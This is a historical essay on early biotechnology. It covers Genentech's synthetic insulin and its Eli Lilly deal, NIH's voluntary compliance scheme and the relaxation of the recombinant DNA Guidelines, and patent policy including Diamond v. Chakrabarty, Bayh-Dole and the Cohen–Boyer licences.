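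But much of the delay at SRI came from nervous managers, and a company founded to clone genes would hardly have had that problem. Genentech's advantage in containment also came from using a synthetic gene, which fell under lighter rules. Gilbert could have cloned a synthetic insulin gene under those rules too, with or without a grant, but he would have needed people who could make and clone synthetic DNA. Kleid says there were almost none in the world. Genentech had hired three of them and had a contract with the chemists at the City of Hope.

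The company's scientists also worked hard because their jobs depended on the result. Yansura's wife remembered him coming home at ten or eleven at night for months. Kleid prepared a backup for each of Goeddel's experiments in case it failed. Their university rivals would have kept their posts if they lost, but Yansura believed Genentech had to come first to survive. In the opening of her history of the company, which Barnes & Noble has published online, Hughes argues that the technology's power alone can't explain why its first commercial use came at Genentech.

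Skill and the use of synthetic DNA therefore explain Genentech's lead better than freedom from grant rules does, although that freedom probably saved some months and a lot of paperwork. Genentech never had to decide whether to use it for insulin, but the freedom would have mattered far more if the company had started from natural human DNA, which its rivals could clone only at P4.

### The contract with Eli Lilly

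Genentech announced the insulin result at a press conference at the City of Hope on 6 September 1978, before any journal had published it. Swanson wanted to attract investors and to push the drug company Eli Lilly into signing a contract that his scientists had thought already existed. Yansura remembers the two companies signing it very soon after the press conference, but he wasn't involved in the negotiations and was speaking 23 years later, so the exact order is uncertain. Academic scientists complained that nobody had reviewed the work and that Genentech hadn't shown its insulin to be active in the body. Yansura accepted that this was partly true but said the company needed the publicity to raise money.

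Lilly was the country's largest producer of insulin from pigs, and it had the most to lose if somebody else sold the human version. According to Kleiner Perkins' *Herb Boyer*, Genentech didn't want to spend heavily on sales and marketing. Yansura says Genentech had only a very small fermenter and could not have scaled up production or taken a drug through the Food and Drug Administration. Lilly did both, and won approval in 1982. In return for the rights to insulin, Genentech received payments as it met technical targets, and later royalties of a few percent of sales.

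The targets, which the company called benchmarks, specified how many milligrams of each chain Genentech had to deliver, for example, or how much protein the bacteria had to produce. The first benchmark may have been just to hand over the plasmids. A payment came every two or three months, and Goeddel would work out how many months of salaries were left. Before one deadline Michael Ross, the company's protein chemist, was desperate for material to send. Yansura remembered a batch he had put in a freezer because he thought it wasn't very good, and it was enough to meet the target.

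Lilly, like NIH, attached conditions to its money, and Genentech didn't get paid if it missed a benchmark. But the conditions Yansura describes covered quantity and yield, not containment.

Genentech's insulin process improved rapidly. At first, only about 5 percent of the protein it purified was insulin, and the rest was beta-galactosidase. Genentech later gave Lilly a gene for proinsulin, in which a third chain links insulin's two chains and helps them fold together, along with a stronger switch to turn the gene on. Kleiner Perkins, which had invested in Genentech and had every reason to praise the Lilly deal, calls it a model for many later partnerships. Genentech did repeat the arrangement almost at once, agreeing in about 1979 to develop a hepatitis B vaccine with the French company Mérieux. Swanson took on other projects mainly to keep the company in business. Genentech kept human growth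 hormone to make and sell itself, and Yansura credits that product with finally giving the company a steady income.

### The share offering and the companies that followed

Genentech went public on 14 October 1980. According to the publisher's description of *Genentech* (Hughes, 2010), the offering raised over $38 million, about 380 times Kleiner Perkins's first investment, and the price went from $35 to $89 within minutes. (Harris gives the peak as $88.) The company had no product on the market and no substantial profit, but it attracted investors because it could show that bacteria made insulin and growth hormone and that a major drug company was paying for the results.

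The scientists owned shares too. When Genentech first offered Yansura stock for $300, he asked for a night to think about it. After the company went public, he realised he could consider retiring in his early thirties. Otherwise little changed for him, because the company still had to deliver results, now to shareholders instead of venture capitalists.

Other firms had started before the offering, and its success helped bring in more money. Cetus, a California company founded in 1971, had used microbes to make chemicals and antibiotics, with early funding from Standard Oil. It took up recombinant DNA only after Genentech's founding, and its own share offering in 1981 raised $108 million. Genex started in Maryland in 1977 to make industrial enzymes. In 1978 Gilbert and Phillip Sharp of MIT founded Biogen, with its headquarters in Geneva and backing from Inco, a mining company. Biogen had no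 laboratories of its own at first, probably because its founders had university laboratories in several European cities and the company, like Genentech, could begin there. Harris attributes the lack of laboratories to the Cambridge moratorium, but the city had lifted that in February 1977.

Genetics Institute and Amgen followed around 1980 or 1981. Kleid knew people at both. Mark Ptashne and Tom Maniatis, whom he had worked with at Harvard, founded Genetics Institute, and he thought of it as a copycat. Marvin Caruthers, who had trained Goeddel and Yansura at the University of Colorado, helped start Amgen. Its early projects included chicken growth hormone and the dye for blue jeans, and Genentech didn't take it very seriously as a competitor.

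### Who had paid for the science

These companies were privately led in deciding to make drugs and in funding the work that turned a barely detectable trace of insulin into a product, but much of the science came from university laboratories. Cohen and Boyer had developed their method at universities, for basic research. Boyer's laboratory, at an NIH-funded university, also built pBR322, the plasmid at the centre of the 1977 certification dispute, which became the standard tool for cloning. In *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*, Betlach (2002) recalls the work there on enzymes and plasmids, both of which Boyer gave freely to other scientists. Government grants were Khorana's main support while his group worked out how to make a gene. Genentech checked its insulin genes with a DNA-reading method that Gilbert, its rival at Harvard, had developed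 with Allan Maxam.

Public money had also paid for the staff's training. Goeddel learned to clone DNA during about a year in Kleid's grant-funded laboratory at SRI, then went straight to work on Genentech's insulin genes.

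## Voluntary compliance by companies and how it was checked

Genentech and Eli Lilly asked NIH for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in large tanks, though they did not need it. NIH's advisory committee, the RAC, began reviewing such requests from private firms in September 1979. In January 1980 NIH added Part VI to the Guidelines to set up a voluntary compliance scheme for companies without NIH money. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, calls this a "quasi-regulatory role" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

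### How a company submitted its work

A company started by setting up an institutional biosafety committee like the ones universities had. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the committee needed at least five members, a fifth of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Members could not review projects in which they had a direct financial interest, a rule that is hard to apply literally in a firm whose staff own shares. The company could send its list of members to NIH, which checked that the committee qualified. Talbot, a senior NIH official, reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that 51 companies had done this.

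The company's scientists then took each project to their committee, which checked it against the Guidelines. The company could also register the project with NIH, or ask NIH to explain a rule or certify a new combination of bacterium and plasmid. Some requests went to the RAC, especially those to grow more than 10 litres of culture. The RAC made a recommendation to the director of NIH, who decided.

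Companies worried that competitors could get the papers they gave to NIH, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Agencies may withhold trade secrets, but the *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, written in 1977 while Congress was considering the bills, argued that this protection was unreliable. The law allowed agencies to withhold secrets but did not require them to, and it gave them ten days to find the papers and decide whether to release them. A former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had complained that about 90 percent of the requests the agency received were industrial espionage.

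The memorandum was lobbying, but it made a good point about timing. A company would have to describe an experiment before doing it, and so before knowing whether it would produce anything worth patenting. If the description became public, the company would have a year to file for a patent in the United States and no time in many other countries.

Part VI dealt with this by letting a company show its papers to the health department's information officer before submitting them. If the officer thought the department would have to release them, the company got them back. The RAC discussed the secret parts of applications in closed session, and NIH consulted the company on the wording of any public notice. These arrangements probably persuaded some firms to take part, but they weakened the review. A company could hold back relevant information even when officials disagreed that it was a trade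 secret. Some RAC members objected to the closed sessions and stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise.

NIH could not punish a company that ignored the scheme or broke a promise made under it, because there was no grant to withdraw.

### The 10-litre limit

Drug companies grow microbes in tanks called fermenters, which can hold thousands of litres. A company that observed the ten-litre limit could study insulin-producing bacteria but could hardly make enough insulin to supply diabetics.

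Culture volume was limited because containment is never perfect, and a larger culture has more bacteria that could escape. A dense culture has roughly a billion bacteria in each millilitre, or ten trillion in 10 litres. If all 10 litres spilled, the EK2 limit of one survivor in 100 million would still allow about 100,000 survivors. A 1,000-litre spill would allow about ten million.

The 1976 NIH guidelines set a 10-litre limit on cultures known to make a harmful product. The 1978 revision extended the limit to all cultures unless NIH, rather than the company, judged that the DNA was "rigorously characterized" and free of harmful sequences. Genentech was well placed to meet this test with its synthetic insulin genes.

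At its September 1979 meeting, the RAC adopted a procedure for exceptions. Applicants had to describe the organism, their laboratory practices and their containment equipment. Talbot records that NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon, a protein that cells make in response to viruses. A company had to apply again each time it wanted to use a larger volume, which many in the industry thought pointless.

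The RAC was also poorly qualified to judge factories. It had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it started reviewing applications. In March 1980 its members weren't sure which federal or state safety rules already covered an ordinary fermentation plant.

In April 1980 NIH published general standards for large-scale work. They set containment levels for big tanks, required a biological safety officer, and called for health monitoring of workers wherever the work needed P3 containment. That September the RAC stopped asking companies for details of their equipment. The application only had to name the containment level, and the company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met it. The RAC still examined the organism and checked that the proposed level was suitable. By 1994 the RAC no longer did this review, and the NIH Guidelines required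 only the local committee's approval for a culture of more than 10 litres.

Within a year of the first applications, NIH had stopped examining each plant on paper and instead published a standard that it relied on companies to meet. This was sensible in that the applications were alike and the RAC knew little about fermenters. But it left the review of each factory to a committee the company had appointed.

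### The vote for compulsory rules

In May 1979, eight months before Part VI took effect, the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for the principle that institutions without NIH funding should have to comply with the Guidelines. The committee had recently gained fourteen new members, six of them non-biologists. But the vote was only advisory, and fewer than half of those taking part had supported the motion. Califano, the secretary of HEW, decided to continue with the voluntary scheme.

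Voluntary compliance was still disputed after the scheme began. At a meeting in June 1980, Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called it "the worst of all possible worlds". She thought it had the benefits of neither regulation nor freedom from it, and that the committee was giving companies a stamp of approval without the authority to do anything. A firm could tell its neighbours that NIH had approved its factory, when NIH had only read an application and couldn't enforce what it said.

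Other critics wrote to Califano's successor that industrial self-policing had never worked. They pointed to nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident had happened less than a year earlier. They also wanted studies that nobody had done for large-scale production, on what would happen if large quantities of recombinant bacteria got into the sewers and how proteins such as insulin and interferon might affect people accidentally exposed to them.

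NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, told the June 1980 meeting that NIH had to avoid becoming a regulator, and most of the speakers wanted the regulatory agencies to take over. Those agencies had been studying the question since January but had not decided what they could do. According to Walters, Fredrickson encouraged RAC members to keep reviewing companies' proposals until other agencies, in this case the FDA, were ready.

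The case for the voluntary scheme was that companies had their own reasons to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment gave two main ones. First, if a recombinant organism injured someone, a court would probably use the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, and a company that had ignored them would almost certainly be found negligent. Insurers would have wanted the rules followed for the same reason, though this is an inference. Second, Congress might still pass a law if companies behaved badly. Companies had also seen local governments make the Guidelines compulsory. Besides Cambridge, Talbot lists Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley and Emeryville among the places that had done so.

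Compliance also cost drug companies fairly little. A stray microbe can ruin a tank of product, so they already had to keep their equipment sealed and sterile, and many of the large-scale standards resembled their existing practice. This is probably the best argument that established firms complied. It is weaker for exploratory laboratory work, where there was no product to protect, and for companies outside the drug industry.

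These incentives could also weaken. A lawsuit deters a company only if the victim can show where the organism came from, which could be very difficult with a bacterium. The threat of a statute was strongest in 1977 and had nearly disappeared by 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment worried about firms that entered the field later, because they hadn't lived through the period when a law seemed inevitable and might be tempted to take shortcuts to catch up.

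### What is known about compliance

Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress states that "most industries" had decided to comply voluntarily, but cites no figures or inspections to support this. The Office of Technology Assessment made the more careful claim that there was "no evidence of industrial noncompliance". The office had some industry connections, since Ronald Cape of Cetus sat on the advisory panel for its report and Genex was one of the main contractors. But the panel also included a member of a trade union's health and safety office, and the report openly criticised the voluntary scheme.

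Fifty-one companies registered committees, and several submitted plans for large-scale production and waited for approval. NIH granted some early applications on condition that it could inspect the premises, and it made at least one inspection. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which researches workplace hazards, visited several manufacturers to gather facts. Under the rules of September 1980, RAC members could also visit companies, but only to collect information.

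There is also some evidence that companies accepted delays because of the Guidelines. Two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the work was prohibited in the United States, and some American drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that its information on this was scanty. Still, a company that planned to ignore the rules would have had no reason to build the facilities. Some of these firms, however, may have had university partners with NIH grants, who had to follow the Guidelines.

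None of this shows how companies behaved in ordinary laboratory work when nobody was watching. The lack of known violations would be stronger evidence of compliance if someone had been in a position to find them. In universities, where grants were at stake and committee minutes were public, three violations had come to light by early 1981. A journalist made the pBR322 affair public, and in the most recent case the scientist's graduate students seem to have raised the alarm. A company employee who reported a breach would have risked a job and perhaps valuable shares. The government also did not know how many firms were doing the work, because the 1980 bill that would have required them to notify it had failed, so it is impossible to say what share of them the fifty-one represented.

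The leading firms probably followed the Guidelines closely when they scaled up their main products. They planned to ask the FDA to approve those products and would have gained little by deceiving NIH first. How well other firms complied is unknown.

### The evidence on risk

While companies were being asked to follow the Guidelines, NIH was loosening them. The main scientific case for doing so concerned *E. coli* K-12.

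In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria, who had been scarce at Asilomar, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether the laboratory strain K-12 could become dangerous. They heard that researchers had failed to make the strain cause disease, even by deliberately giving it genes from harmful bacteria. A bacterium needs many traits working together to infect someone and spread, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. According to Talbot, the consensus was that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

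Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, tested one of the original fears. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in young hamsters. Their group inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12 bacteria in a P4 laboratory. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, then looked for antibodies, which would show that the virus had multiplied in the animals. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

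The group also injected animals with the DNA alone, without the bacteria. Viral DNA cut free of the plasmid infected mice, so cloning hadn't damaged it. Some recombinant molecules carrying two copies of the viral DNA end to end could also cause infection. In hamsters, some of the injected DNA produced tumours.

Both sides cited these results after they appeared in 1979. Supporters of looser rules concluded that a tumour virus was far less dangerous inside K-12 than on its own, because the bacterium acted as a barrier. Critics stressed that recombinant DNA had infected some animals and given others tumours. Supporters had the better argument about the accident people had feared, a worker swallowing the bacteria, because most of the harmful effects appeared only when researchers purified the DNA and injected it. But the experiments covered only one virus in one species of bacterium, and had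 no bearing on whether bacteria that secreted a hormone could harm someone.

Talbot writes that by 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years with no demonstrated hazard. This is strong evidence against a common and serious danger, but weaker evidence against one that is rare or hard for doctors to trace to a laboratory.

### How the rules were relaxed

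The RAC began drafting looser rules in the spring of 1977, but NIH did not issue them until December 1978. After that, NIH revised the Guidelines about every three months.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for those of least concern; a procedure for future revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many scientists notify only their local committee |
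| November 1980 | NIH stops registering or reviewing experiments whose containment level the Guidelines specify, about 97 percent of those permitted |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most K-12 experiments |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules with fewer prior approvals, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

By early 1981, scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest physical and biological containment levels. Reducing the paperwork also removed some useful checks. One earlier applicant had failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A RAC member who knew the species noticed the omission, and the RAC turned the application down. After November 1980, an experiment with a containment level already in the Guidelines would go only to a local committee, which might not have a member who knew the species.

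NIH did not adopt a 1981 proposal, favored by some scientists, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code for everyone. McGarity and Bayer report strong public support for keeping them mandatory. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on the revision. Her version kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH money and kept prior review for certain experiments.

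### Evidence or commercial pressure?

The scientists' own explanation is that they had overestimated the danger and corrected the rules as they learned more. Some thought the correction took too long. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining by early 1979 that the RAC was starting to look like a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Walters thinks Asilomar and the RAC delayed research by two or three years at most, and that the delay was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

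The historian Susan Wright disputes this in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She describes the changes from 1979 as the dismantling of the NIH controls, and says the interests of industry and universities played a large part. She also argues that scientists had narrowed the question. At Falmouth they agreed that K-12 would not become an epidemic germ, but this did not settle whether it might harm an individual worker or pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria. She treats a 1979 proposal by Rowe and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, as the first step in the dismantling. Rowe was therefore both a source of the evidence and a leading advocate of acting on it. This is common in a small field and doesn't make his experiment wrong, but it means that few outsiders decided what the results implied.

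The timing is evidence against commercial pressure as the main cause of the first relaxation. NIH published its draft of looser rules in September 1977, a year before Genentech announced human insulin and before the company had its own laboratory. University scientists had a non-commercial interest in looser rules, because they wanted to get on with their experiments. The evidence on E. coli K-12 justified much of what they asked for.

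By 1979 industry had much more at stake. McGarity and Bayer observe that anxiety about the research declined just as its commercial value became clear. Walters notes that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, probably both because they were reading the same studies and because none wanted to lose the industry to another country.

Commercial pressure is clearest in the treatment of large-scale production. Falmouth and the polyoma experiments examined what K-12 could do to an animal or a person, which gave some reassurance about a factory using the same strain. They did not test spills from large tanks, or years of exposure to bacteria making a human hormone. The 10-litre limit was relaxed when it was because companies had products to make. In September 1980, a year after the RAC began reviewing companies' applications and five months after NIH published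 its large-scale standards, the head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration told NIH that she would need about two more years to decide how to protect the workers.

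## Patents: what they paid for and what safety conditions they carried

NIH had nothing to withhold from a company that ignored the voluntary scheme, but the Patent Office had patents. A company that had spent years getting a bacterium to make a hormone wanted to stop competitors from copying it, and only the government could give it that protection. In the late 1970s officials tried twice to use this as leverage, first by offering faster examination to applicants who followed the NIH Guidelines and then by trying to write the containment standards into licences.

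### What a patent allows

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, which in the United States was then 17 years from the grant. In return, the owner publishes a description detailed enough for others in the field to repeat the work.

A patent does not give its owner permission to use the invention. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* gives the example of new drugs, for which the Patent Office generally granted patents long before the Food and Drug Administration let anyone sell them. The owner may also need a licence from another patent holder. For example, a company with a patent on a way of making insulin in bacteria could still infringe a patent on the method of cloning genes.

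A company without a patent may still use its invention if no other law forbids it, though its competitors may use it too. Refusing a patent therefore withholds a reward but doesn't prohibit anything.

### Diamond v. Chakrabarty

In 1977 the Patent Office would not patent living organisms, apart from certain plants. It would patent a method of using a microbe to make an antibiotic, and the antibiotic itself, but not the microbe. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, was already challenging this rule. He had made a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil, and he hoped it would clean up spills. He made it without recombinant DNA, by getting bacteria to pass whole natural plasmids to one another until one strain carried several. The examiner allowed his claims to the method, and to the bacteria mixed with a floating material such as straw, but rejected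 his claim to the bacteria themselves.

The Supreme Court decided in Chakrabarty's favour in June 1980, by five votes to four. The law allowed patents on any new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter". Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, thought Congress had meant these words broadly, and quoted the phrase "anything under the sun that is made by man" from a 1952 committee report. The test was whether the organism was a product of nature or of human work, and Chakrabarty's bacterium counted as human work because no bacterium in nature had its abilities.

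The government argued that Congress had passed laws in 1930 and 1970 to protect new plants, and that these laws would have been unnecessary if living things were already patentable. Justice William Brennan accepted this argument in his dissent. He added that the 1970 law had expressly excluded bacteria, and that Congress should decide whether to extend patents to them.

The People's Business Commission, an activist group led by Jeremy Rifkin that opposed genetic engineering, also filed a brief warning the Court of pollution, disease and a loss of genetic diversity. Burger replied that refusing patents would not end the research or its risks, since scientists had done much of it without knowing whether they could patent the results. At most, he wrote, the decision would speed up or slow down research. He thought judges were not competent to weigh the dangers, and that people who feared them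 should go to Congress.

This was sound as patent law, but if patents speed up research, they also speed up whatever risks come with it. Withholding patents would still have been a poor way to control those risks, because it would have denied protection to harmless and dangerous organisms alike, and companies could have kept their methods secret instead. Burger's answer was weak in practice because Congress had spent three years failing to pass a law on recombinant DNA and was no longer trying very hard.

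The decision mattered less to the new companies than its fame suggests, because they could already patent their methods and the proteins they made. But a patent on the bacterium itself was easier to enforce, and the ruling showed investors that the courts would not treat biology as a special case. Genentech, which had filed a brief supporting Chakrabarty, sold shares to the public four months after the ruling. General Electric never used Chakrabarty's bacterium on an oil spill.

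The Supreme Court later narrowed what inventors can patent. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), it rejected a patent on using the level of a drug's by-products in the blood to adjust the dose, because the link between the two was a law of nature. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), it held that a company could not patent a human gene just because it had isolated the gene from the body. DNA that scientists had made in the laboratory without some segments of the natural gene could still qualify. Genentech's synthetic insulin genes would probably have qualified too. *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) limited how much a company can claim. Amgen had described 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, and the Court found that Amgen hadn't taught others how to make them all.

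### Who owned inventions made with public money

General Electric owned Chakrabarty's bacterium because he worked there. Ownership was more complicated at universities, where the government had often paid for the work. Before 1980 each federal agency had its own patent policy. The National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) explains the policy that covered NIH grants. The health department, HEW, had standing agreements that gave 72 institutions, including Stanford and the University of California, first option on any invention. Other institutions had to petition for each invention, and the department had granted 162 of 178 petitions.

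Under the standing agreements, the government could use the invention without paying. A university had to try to license it to all qualified applicants before giving one company exclusive rights. Exclusive rights normally ended three years after the first sale or eight years after the licence began, whichever came first. The department could demand further licences if public health or safety required them.

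The Bayh-Dole Act of December 1980 replaced this patchwork with one rule for all agencies. Universities, other non-profit institutions and small businesses could now choose to own what they invented with federal money. For universities with an HEW agreement, this made an existing privilege permanent and secure. Nelsen (2019), in *Licensing Technology from Academic and Government*, lists the main conditions, none of which concerns how safely a licensee works. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes, the inventors get a share of the royalties, and the university must spend the rest on research and education. An exclusive licensee must make in the United States a substantial part of what it sells there. Licences must also require companies to put the invention to use, and the university reports on their progress.

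The Act also gave agencies "march-in" rights, the power to make a patent owner license an invention to others if the owner fails to develop it or to meet health or safety needs. The power is a way to get more companies making a product, not to restrict a dangerous one. In 2010 patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, asked NIH to march in because the only American supplier of their drug couldn't make enough. NIH refused, and through 2024 no agency had used the power.

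Later disputes have been about ownership and money. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an invention belongs first to the inventor, even when federal money paid for it, so a university must get the inventor to sign it over. A Stanford researcher had signed his rights over to Cetus while learning a technique there. In August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused Harvard of neglecting its duties under the Act and threatened to take over its patents or license them to others. His complaints were about disclosure, American manufacturing and development of the inventions, not laboratory safety.

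### The Cohen–Boyer patents

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made their invention in 1973, so it came under the older HEW system. Cohen (2009), in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that the patent began with a May 1974 *New York Times* article. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, read it and telephoned him. Reimers had come to the university from industry, according to the abstract of Reimers (1998), *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*. Cohen doubted that anyone could patent basic research, especially when it depended on years of other people's work. Reimers told him that every invention depends on other people's work, and that without a patent companies would use this one without paying.

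Stanford filed the application in November 1974. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that this was during the pause in research, which Cohen and Boyer had both publicly supported in July. The filing deadline offers an innocent explanation for the timing. The two men had published their method in November 1973, and American law gave them one year to file, so waiting for the Asilomar meeting would have meant losing the patent. They had already lost their rights in most other countries by publishing first. The pause also covered certain experiments, not patents. Even so, Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, and some others knew about Stanford's plans, so they went to Asilomar aware that the university might profit from a technique whose dangers they were about to judge.

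The patent application caused a long argument at Stanford. Bertram Rowland, the university's patent attorney, decided that Cohen and Boyer were the only inventors because they had worked out the idea together in Hawaii in November 1972. He asked their co-authors to sign statements that they had not invented anything. Robert Helling and John Morrow refused. Berg objected that others had contributed, and that the patent would damage Stanford's credibility in the debate over safety. An anonymous reviewer wrote in July 1975 that a process so basic to research arguably belonged in the public domain.

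Cohen, a party to this quarrel, insists that Berg's experiments contributed nothing to the invention. Yi gives much more credit to Berg's department, where a graduate student, Peter Lobban, had proposed in 1969 to use bacteria with recombined genes to make human hormones. The Patent Office had to decide who had made a working method, and Cohen's case was strong on that question but weaker on who deserved credit for the field.

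Stanford also had to decide who could use the method. It usually gave one company an exclusive licence, on the theory that no company would risk the cost of development without one. Robert Swanson wanted an exclusive licence for Genentech, and in June 1976 Stanford was considering it. Cohen wrote to Reimers that granting it would harm the university's reputation and his own. He expected the companies left out to use the published method and ignore the patent. Stanford decided to license the method to any company that wanted it. Cohen also argued for a low royalty, because the patent applied only in the United States and a high royalty would drive laboratories abroad.

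The Patent Office granted the first patent, on the process, on 2 December 1980, and later granted two more on products. By the time they expired in 1997, the patents had brought in more than $250 million from over 450 companies. The average was about $550,000 per company, although firms with successful drugs paid far more. Genentech's share offering had raised about seventy times that average in one day, so the licences were not a serious obstacle to a well-funded company.

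Under the formula Cohen describes, Stanford's licensing office first took 15 percent, or $37.5 million of a round $250 million. Stanford and the University of California split the remaining $212.5 million evenly, for $106.25 million each. Stanford then divided its half equally among the medical school, the inventor's department and the inventor, for about $35.4 million each. The licensing office also deducted its expenses, so the real amounts were somewhat smaller. The formula set aside nothing for checking on licensees. Reimers put aside $200,000 in 1981, but for possible lawsuits over the patents.

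### Faster examination for applicants who followed the Guidelines

The Department of Commerce, which included the Patent Office, made the first attempt to use patents to promote safety. In an order published on 13 January 1977, it offered to move recombinant DNA applications to the front of the queue, which could save up to six months. To qualify, applicants doing experiments in the field had to state that they followed the NIH Guidelines.

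The applicant could leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger patent rights. This was a large exception, because companies feared they would lose foreign patents if they described their experiments to NIH in advance. The Department of Commerce argued that without the exception almost every inventor would turn down the offer, and the public would get neither earlier disclosure nor safer laboratories. It suggested writing separate guidelines for private research that would call for the same disclosures to the government but legally protect what companies disclosed.

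In effect, companies could promise to follow the containment rules while skipping the parts that let outsiders examine their plans, and nobody would inspect the laboratory. Patent law might have provided one indirect check. American courts can refuse to enforce a patent whose owner deceived the Patent Office, so a competitor accused of infringement would have had a good reason to look for a false statement about safety.

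The reward was also less attractive than it seemed. A patent ran for 17 years from its grant, so an earlier grant meant an earlier expiry. In 1995, Cohen suspected that Stanford had come to regret pushing for a quick decision, because sales of drugs made with the method were still rising fast and the patent was due to expire in two years. A drug company that expected years of testing might have preferred to wait. The offer would have appealed more to a small firm that needed a patent to show investors.

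The order did have one advantage over the bills in Congress: it covered foreign inventors. They filed more than half of the "high-technology" patent applications in the United States, and no American safety law could apply to their laboratories at home.

The offer lasted less than two months. Some people misread it as excusing private laboratories from the Guidelines, which had never bound them, and members of Congress complained. Joseph Califano, the secretary of HEW, asked the commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, to withdraw it while the Interagency Committee considered the matter. The Department of Commerce suspended the order on 9 March, except for inventions that made the research safer. Most of the committee wanted to restore it because it gave companies some reason to follow the Guidelines until Congress passed a law. Califano received their views in April but, according to the National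 Institutes of Health, took no action because he was waiting for that law. Congress never passed it, and only the part of the order covering safety inventions survived. That part was still in the Patent Office's examining manual decades later.

### Containment standards in licences

The second attempt started in June 1976, when Stanford's vice president for public affairs, Robert Rosenzweig, asked NIH whether the university should patent recombinant DNA inventions at all, given how worried the public was. Stanford already planned to require licensees to follow the Guidelines. Cohen had said so that month at a scientific meeting in Boston, where participants were uneasy about the patent.

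Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, asked scientists, companies and other agencies for advice. Most of the companies that replied could accept a safety condition in licences, but only temporarily. Several people doubted the condition would work. One noted that universities couldn't monitor their licensees, so the federal government would have to. Another thought universities should do the monitoring, since the government didn't normally police patent licences. The Department of Justice wanted the government to own the inventions, but no other agency agreed.

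Fredrickson replied to Stanford on 2 March 1978 that universities could go on patenting recombinant DNA inventions under their existing agreements. HEW would amend each agreement so that a university could license such an invention only to a company that gave assurance it would meet the physical and biological containment standards in the Guidelines. NIH admitted in its analysis that this was "not an adequate substitute" for legislation, but thought it worth doing while there was none. In theory, this NIH policy would apply the safety standards even to licensees that had never taken public money.

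The condition covered containment, but it didn't require a licensee to set up a biosafety committee or report its experiments to anyone. It also came too late to cover Genentech's cloning of the genes for somatostatin, insulin and growth hormone, because nobody needed a Cohen–Boyer licence until the patent was granted in December 1980. Seven months later, in July 1981, NIH exempted most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 from the Guidelines, so the condition then required little for much of the industry's ordinary work.

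NIH also believed that using a patented invention purely for research was not infringement. If that was right, a company could finish its laboratory work before it needed a licence, and the safety condition would have applied mainly to production. In *Roche v. Bolar* (1984), however, a federal appeals court held that research for business purposes did infringe. Companies then needed a licence for their laboratory work as well, but NIH had already exempted much of that work from the Guidelines.

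Enforcement depended on the university. Stanford's *Invention Disclosure*, a set of forms from the mid-1970s, includes its standard exclusive licence. This was not the Cohen–Boyer licence, but it gives an idea of what a university then thought it needed to check. Stanford could examine a company's accounts once a year to verify royalties, and the company had to report its progress towards selling a product. The form gave Stanford no right to inspect a laboratory, but it let Stanford end the licence for any breach the company failed to correct within 90 days of a warning.

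Losing the right to clone genes would have been a severe punishment for a biotechnology company, arguably worse than losing a grant was for a professor. But Stanford had little reason to impose it, because it would have given up royalties, and probably paid for a lawsuit, to enforce a rule that protected people in someone else's laboratory. Non-exclusive licensing applied the condition to many more companies than an exclusive licence would have, but it also left one small office to monitor hundreds of licensees. Cohen's detailed account of the licensing mentions no inspections and no licence that Stanford ended over containment.

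Yi finds little evidence that patenting regulated the use of the technology, and cites the breach of the Guidelines at UCSF during the race to clone insulin. That example is a poor test of the licences because the breach happened in early 1977, before Fredrickson had approved the condition and almost four years before there was a patent to license. The better evidence for Yi's conclusion is that nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

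### Patents and investment

Supporters of patents argued that they brought in private money, and officials at HEW thought they could prove it. Companies had committed about $24 million to developing inventions from the standing agreements, and another $53 million to inventions that universities had petitioned to own. The National Institutes of Health treated these sums as evidence that a patent was a primary factor in getting research to the public. The sums are weaker evidence than that, because they don't show what the companies would have spent on the inventions they licensed if everyone could have used them freely.

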